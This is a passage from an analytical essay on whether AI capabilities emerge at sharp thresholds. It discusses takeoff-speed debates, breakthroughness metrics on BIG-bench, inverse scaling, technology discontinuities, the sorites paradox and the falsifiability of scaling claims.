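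AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* disputes the comparison. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and getting on with others in the short term, not for building rockets. By that standard, it isn't clear that early humans were far ahead of other apes. If evolution had selected chimpanzees for technology all along, they might have become somewhat worse engineers than we are, with brains still the size of a chimpanzee's, and the gap would look much smaller.

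The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because evolution never selected for skill at it, and that human ability rose quickly once it began to matter for survival. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise more continuously. He still expected the change to be fast, predicting that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

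This reply is strongest for abilities that developers deliberately train and weaker for by-products. Pretraining selects for predicting text, much as evolution selected for leaving offspring in apes. Some abilities that nobody selected for directly, such as the Delphi models' grade-school math, stayed near zero before they rose. But developers, unlike evolution, can measure such an ability as soon as it appears and then deliberately train for it.

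AI Impacts also questions whether individual intelligence explains the gap. People succeed largely because language lets them keep and share what others have discovered. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent a rocket, and probably not even a wheel.

Suppose each generation makes 10 useful discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. By the same formula as for the pile, knowledge levels off at 100 discoveries if the share is 90% and at 1,000 if it is 99%, so a modest improvement in memory and teaching multiplies the total by ten. If existing knowledge also helps people make new discoveries, the total may keep growing without limit. Culture is therefore a good explanation of how slightly better brains could have had enormous effects.

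Language models learn from human writing, so they started with most of the culture that our ancestors had to accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, language and science may not be thresholds for AI. But AI systems mostly lack a culture of their own. If a million copies of a model could each learn from their work and pass on nearly all of what they learned to the others, the share of that knowledge they retained could matter more than how clever any one copy was.

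AI Impacts also remained unconvinced by the general argument for an intelligence explosion, because positive feedback is common but rarely becomes strong enough to dominate everything else. It said it could change its mind if quantitative models of the feedback predicted very fast growth. Quantitative models now exist, and their predictions depend on whether r is above or below 1.

### Jumps to universality

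In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes a threshold that doesn't depend on feedback. He argues that a gradually improving system can make a "jump to universality", after which it can do everything of a certain kind. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits whose values depend on their position are enough to write any whole number.

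Computers are the best-known example. In the 1820s, Charles Babbage began work on a machine that could calculate certain mathematical tables. An engineer could have extended it to new kinds of calculation by adding parts for each one. Babbage later designed a machine that would follow a program and choose its next step based on earlier results, though he never finished building it. With enough time and memory, a machine of that sort can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A list of the calculations it can do is therefore no longer an adequate description. The relevant questions are which program a calculation needs and how long that program will take.

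Deutsch believes that people made a jump of this kind too, and can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, humans differ in kind from other apes, even though brains grew gradually. It would be hard to test a machine for the same ability, because any benchmark has a finite number of questions, and a system could pass it with a long enough list of separate skills.

In one sense, the idea applies to AI trivially, because every language model runs on a universal computer, which could already carry out any procedure that intelligence requires, given enough time and memory. But training may not find that procedure. The small network that learned clock arithmetic replaced its memorized answers with a general rule, but the rule worked only for numbers up to 112. Similarly, networks that can add 40-digit numbers after training on 35-digit ones may still fail at 4,000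 digits.

Deutsch argues that universality requires error correction, which is why universal computers are digital. Their circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1, so small disturbances don't build up over billions of steps. A language model has no such safeguard unless it corrects its own mistakes, so even rare errors can ruin a long chain of steps.

A model can avoid part of this problem by writing a program and having an ordinary computer carry out the long calculation. This gives it the use of a universal machine, but it still has to choose which program to write. The models in Epoch AI's test could write and run any program within their computing budget, but they did not find the method that human researchers had found.

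## Does every capability have a threshold?

Every capability has a threshold in a trivial sense. A score that rises from 20% to 80% has to pass 50% on the way, and anyone can call 50% the threshold. The same is true of any quantity that rises steadily and gets high enough. A child who grows from 1 meter to 1.8 meters will at some point reach the 1.4-meter minimum for a roller coaster and be allowed to ride, even though nothing unusual happened to her growth.

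It is harder to tell whether anything except the line changes at that point. One test is to imagine moving the line. If the park lowers its mark to 1.3 meters, children start riding younger, but repainting the marks on a thermometer doesn't change the temperature at which water freezes.

### Lines that people draw

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs of computation to train it. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

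Suppose one developer stays 1% below the limit and another goes 1% above it. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, the second model's loss would be about 0.0006 nats lower, a difference no user could notice. EU law allows for such cases. A developer above the limit can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing one.

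The level of ability that the compute limit corresponds to also changes over time. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the limit.

Companies tend to define their levels by what a model can do. Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. This is a use threshold, because the help would change what those people can do. But somebody has to decide which test results show that a model has reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it applied the level's protections because it could no longer rule this out.

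### Measuring how sudden a rise is

To find out whether a threshold marks a real change in capability, researchers can check whether progress is concentrated at one point. The BIG-bench project tried this in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers assembled its 204 tasks. On most of them, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size, but on others it stayed near zero for a while and then jumped.

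They described each task with two numbers. Put the models in order of size, and let a *step* be the difference between one model's score and the next. Let R be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest. Then

linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

One huge step greatly raises the mean but hardly affects the median, so it lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness. The table applies both formulas to invented scores.

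| Pattern | Scores of five models, smallest first (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Late leap | 10, 11, 12, 13, 50 | 2.2 | 40 |
| Early leap, then level | 10, 47, 48, 49, 50 | 2.2 | 40 |
| Erratic rise | 10, 30, 15, 45, 50 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Steady decline | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The late leap and the early one get the same results because the formulas don't depend on the order of the steps. The size of the leap hardly matters either. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.2, 25.3 and 27.0 have a breakthroughness of 20, although the total gain is only two points.

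The breakthroughness score depends heavily on the number of models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a well-known jump in three-digit addition, from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Its breakthroughness is only 1.5. Three models give only two steps, so the median equals the mean and the formula can't detect a leap.

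Researchers also disagree about how high a breakthroughness score should be to count as emergence. In part of their survey of BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues counted only results above 100. Berti and colleagues find this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might qualify. Yet their own example of a leap, in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a breakthroughness of only 8.5. Breakthroughness is a reasonable way to search a large collection for tasks worth a closer look, but any cutoff is another threshold that researchers have to stipulate.

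### Do multi-step tasks improve more suddenly?

According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author also worked on BIG-bench, performance improved gradually on tasks that depended on knowledge or memory, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or parts, or with brittle scoring rules. One would expect this pattern if a model needs several skills at once and gets no credit until it has them all.

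Later work supports this only as a loose tendency. For the 2022 list of emergent abilities, researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand.

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Jumped only with PaLM | 42 |
| Stayed at chance in every model | 45 |
| Other, including too noisy to judge or unrelated to scale | 40 |

The tasks that improved smoothly included general knowledge, as expected, but also simple arithmetic and counting objects. Those that improved suddenly included logical deduction and questions about Hinduism and sports. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks improved suddenly, and many tasks with several steps did not improve at all. Berti and colleagues report that earlier studies found no clear trend in which types of task are most emergent.

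By this count, smooth improvement was not the most common pattern, whereas BIG-bench's creators had found it on most tasks. The sorting required judgment and included PaLM, a newer and larger model. The 42 tasks on which only PaLM succeeded would have looked flat before PaLM. The 45 tasks that still looked flat included a set of Python programming problems. Today's models write Python routinely, so a flat line may mean only that nobody has yet trained a good enough model.

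The gaps between model sizes also affect the result. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) filled in these gaps by testing copies of Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, saved during training. They followed 12 tasks that improved steadily from one finished model to the next and 6 that improved suddenly. On the sudden tasks, accuracy climbed rapidly once the models' loss fell below about 2.1 nats, but it didn't leap between one saved copy and the next. The apparent jumps came from comparing only finished models, although the accuracy curve still bent at about that loss. The study had only six sudden tasks, all multiple-choice, and scores fluctuated a lot, so it can't show that every jump would disappear with closer sampling.

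The two BIG-bench measures can even give conflicting results for a single task. Zhao and colleagues used them to choose two contrasting random seeds on their counting task, one with a jump and one with a nearly straight rise. Breakthroughness therefore describes a particular series of training runs, and only indirectly the capability.

### Scores that level off or get worse

Some benchmark curves never turn sharply upward. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025), who collected leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Gains leveled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one. On three of the harder benchmarks, including one of difficult math problems, scores then declined.

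This is good evidence that average scores across many developers' models rarely jump, but poor evidence about single abilities, because an average can hide a jump in one of them. It also doesn't show that ability has a ceiling, since a small recent model may have had better training than a large old one.

Other scores fall steadily as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, and present 11. One is *hindsight neglect*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* explains. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the solved examples it sees in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. The question then describes a good bet that lost, such as one with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10. A model that has learned from the examples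 to look only at the outcome will wrongly call it a bad bet, and larger models made this mistake more often.

But a decline can reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of the eleven tasks rose again with even larger models. With one demonstration in the prompt, scores on all eleven became U-shaped or flat. Such a reversal is better evidence of a real change than a steep climb is, because rescaling the scores can't remove it. The larger models may have replaced a shortcut with a better method, though the scores alone can't show this.

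The contest can't show how common such declines are, because entrants set out to find them. In the hand-sorted BIG-bench list, performance fell with scale on only five of the 210 tasks, and four of those tested for social bias.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems from ordinary benchmarks. When Hakim asked for short answers to these problems, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, which suggests that writing long answers had caused some of their errors. The evidence is weak because Hakim selected problems on which the large models had done badly. They probably did badly on some of these by chance, and on those problems almost any change to the prompt would tend to raise their scores.

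A lower score can also be an improvement. Xia and colleagues generated text to which a small model assigned a much higher probability than a large one did. The text was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Larger models were worse at predicting it because they had learned that people seldom write such sentences.

### How often technologies jump

Technologies other than AI have longer records. AI Impacts searched them for *discontinuities*, cases in which a single advance pushed some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain:

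size in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) / usual gain per year

If chess programs usually gain 50 rating points a year and a new one arrives 250 points above the trend, the discontinuity is five years of progress. The result depends on how researchers draw the old trend, which is a matter of judgment. AI Impacts gives the real jump in chess ratings as a bit over five years on one page and about four on another.

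At an early stage, AI Impacts had verified about five discontinuities larger than ten years of progress and concluded that they were rare. Its finished investigation listed ten events that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten included the first nuclear weapons and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. These counts can't be used to estimate how likely a given technology is to progress discontinuously, because the researchers concentrated on cases where someone already suspected a discontinuity.

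AI Impacts also excluded measures that start at zero. The number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by the formula. Any new product would show the same jump. The same caution applies when an AI first solves a problem on a new benchmark. AI Impacts argues that if a first step matters, some broader measure that was already improving should jump too. For the first AI to prove a theorem, that measure might be the number of important theorems proved each year.

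However, a discontinuity in time is different from a threshold in ability. A developer who skips several model sizes can produce a discontinuity without any threshold in ability. Chess programs passed a use threshold when they overtook the best human players, but there was no discontinuity in their progress. The rarity of large discontinuities is therefore a reason to doubt that the next model will be far above trend, but it does not imply that the model's effects will be small.

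### When is a pile of sand a heap?

A real change can take place without a sharp boundary. An ancient Greek puzzle, usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus, illustrates this. It is called the *sorites paradox*, from the Greek word for heap. Its premises are that one grain of sand is not a heap, and that adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. It follows that no number of grains makes a heap. Each step seems right, but the conclusion is plainly false.

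Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody can know that number. On this view, even a vague ability such as "can write good essays" has a precise threshold. Supervaluationists hold that people could make the word "heap" precise in many acceptable ways. Each way sets a boundary, so it is true that there is a boundary somewhere, but no particular number is the right one.

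Others accept degrees of truth. Suppose 10,000 grains are definitely a heap and each grain makes "this is a heap" truer by 0.0001. The claim that one more grain makes no difference is then 99.99% true. That is close enough to accept once, but over 10,000 uses the small errors add up to the full difference between "definitely not a heap" and "definitely a heap".

All three views agree that a single grain differs from a heap. Similarly, people may be unable to name the model that first "could program", but this doesn't mean that GPT-2 could do it or that Claude Opus 4.6 can't.

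The paradox also applies to the phrase "the same but better", which may be accurate for each model in a series compared with the one before it, but not for the tenth compared with the first. A company that revises its plans only when a new release differs greatly from the last one could keep the same plans for years, even though its current model has little in common with the one it planned for.

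### Does quantity turn into quality?

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel discussed the paradox of the heap in the early nineteenth century and thought people were wrong to dismiss it as a joke. In his view, a thing can grow or shrink within certain limits and remain what it is, so its size seems not to matter, but past those limits it becomes something else. Water, for example, gets steadily colder and then turns to ice. In one of his stories, a farmer adds to his donkey's load ounce by ounce, seeing no harm each time, until the donkey collapses.

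Friedrich Engels turned this into a general law of nature, society and thought. One of his examples in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) is a family of acids. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms to formic acid makes acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and adding the same atoms again makes another new substance. He also quotes Napoleon on the French cavalry, who rode poorly but were well disciplined, and the Mamelukes, who rode superbly but lacked discipline. According to Napoleon, two Mamelukes could beat three Frenchmen, a hundred of each were equally matched, and a thousand Frenchmen always beat 1,500 Mamelukes.

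These examples have less in common than Engels suggests. Freezing is a sharp physical transition. The cavalry result is a use threshold, where an advantage that grows with numbers gradually outweighs one that doesn't. The acids are different substances, but the first four boil at about 101, 118, 141 and 164 degrees Celsius. A chemist could make a good guess at the fifth from these figures alone, so a quantitative description is adequate for boiling points.

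The main objection is that the law fits any outcome. A believer can say that quantity has turned into quality if a change is sudden, and that the quantity is still too small if nothing happens. Glass softens gradually as it warms and has no exact melting point, but a believer can still call liquid glass a new quality. The philosopher Karl Popper complained in 1940 that dialectic, the method behind the law, is so vague that its users can explain an unexpected result as easily as the predicted one.

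Hegel's defenders can answer that he was analyzing concepts, not making forecasts. A modest version of his point is sound. Describing a change as gradual doesn't prove that it produced nothing new, as Anderson's series of molecules also shows. But forecasters need more specific claims that an experiment could refute, such as "Water freezes at 0 degrees at normal pressure."

### What would count against a threshold?

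*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) raises a similar objection to claims about AI. It separates two hypotheses. The *weak scaling hypothesis* is that a model's prediction error falls as a power law as compute increases. It would be false if the error stopped falling or followed another pattern. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it testable but uninteresting in itself, because people care about scaling laws only if lower error brings new abilities.

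The *strong scaling hypothesis* is that as error falls, new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute the hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model has no new ability, a supporter can always expect one from an even larger model.

This criticism applies to the general hypothesis but not to every claim about a threshold. One example would confirm that "some ability will emerge at some scale," and no number of failures could refute it. But a single experiment could refute a more specific claim, such as "in models trained like these, math scores will start to climb when the loss falls to 2.2." Snell and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for a set of programming problems, and Lubana and colleagues predicted how a threshold would move when they changed the data. Anyone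 who makes such a claim has to drop unpredictability from the definition of a threshold, because otherwise a successful forecast would count against the claim.

A specific claim of a threshold can fail in several ways. Models of intermediate size may have intermediate scores, or the jump may move when researchers change the scoring rule. The older model may also succeed with more attempts or better tools.

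*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check for this last possibility. The method separates tasks that a new generation of models can solve for the first time from those it only solves more reliably or efficiently. A model gets credit for a task only if at least two independent attempts succeed, which rules out single lucky successes. But this rule can still make gradual progress look like a jump. With ten attempts at a task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 9% chance of getting credit, and one that succeeds 20% of the time has a 62% chance. To show that the older model lacked the ability, a researcher would need to give it many more attempts.

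Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question what the tests measure. People's scores on different intelligence tests correlate, which is a reason to think the tests measure something real. Commentators have given language models IQ scores from the same tests, but without that pattern of correlations the scores may mean very little. A real jump in a test score might then not reflect a jump in the ability the test was designed to measure. For example, Zhao and colleagues' small models split into two groups on MMLU mainly according to whether they had learned to answer in the right format. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their predictions before testing and use several kinds of metric.

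### Five capabilities compared

The table applies this standard to five capabilities. The last column gives a result that would count against each claim.

| Capability | Most likely threshold | Main evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | None overall, perhaps a mechanism threshold for each fact | Smooth scores on many knowledge tasks, with sharp drops in loss on a few single tokens | Gradual learning of single facts in closely spaced copies of a model |
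| Long arithmetic | Measurement threshold, and a mechanism threshold in small networks | GPT-3's jump disappeared under partial credit, but small networks split into successes and failures | A jump in large models that survives partial credit, or small networks with scores spread evenly between failure and success |
| Chess | Use threshold, at a different level for each opponent | About fifty years of progress from beginner's level to the best human's | A sudden gain against opponents of every strength |
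| Multi-day programming | Use threshold, at a different level for each project | Claude Opus 4.6 finished a compiler that earlier models could not | An older model finishing the same project with the same tools |
| Automated AI research | Possibly a feedback threshold | Faster progress at Anthropic, and an estimated loop strength of 0.56 | A pace that levels off under full automation while staff and computing power grow as before |

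Factual recall comes closest to having no threshold that matters, because learning a single fact barely changes a model's score on a general knowledge test. But a doctor who needs a particular fact would still notice when the model learned it.

Arithmetic has two thresholds with different causes. GPT-3's jump came from the scoring rule, so we can learn little from it about how the model adds. The scoring rule alone doesn't explain the split among the small networks, but nobody has shown that large language models learn addition in the same all-or-nothing way.

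In chess and programming, the threshold depends on something outside the model, such as the opponent's strength in chess. Computers could beat weak beginners decades before they could beat Kasparov, so there was no single point at which they "could play chess". The evidence from programming is weaker because Claude Opus 4.5 may not have had the same tools as its successor.

Automated AI research is the only one of the five where crossing the threshold would change the later course of progress. It also has the weakest evidence. Anthropic's faster pace is consistent with a feedback loop either below or above the threshold, and the estimate of 0.56 relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. A company could cross a use threshold by automating its research and still see progress slow as ideas became harder to find.
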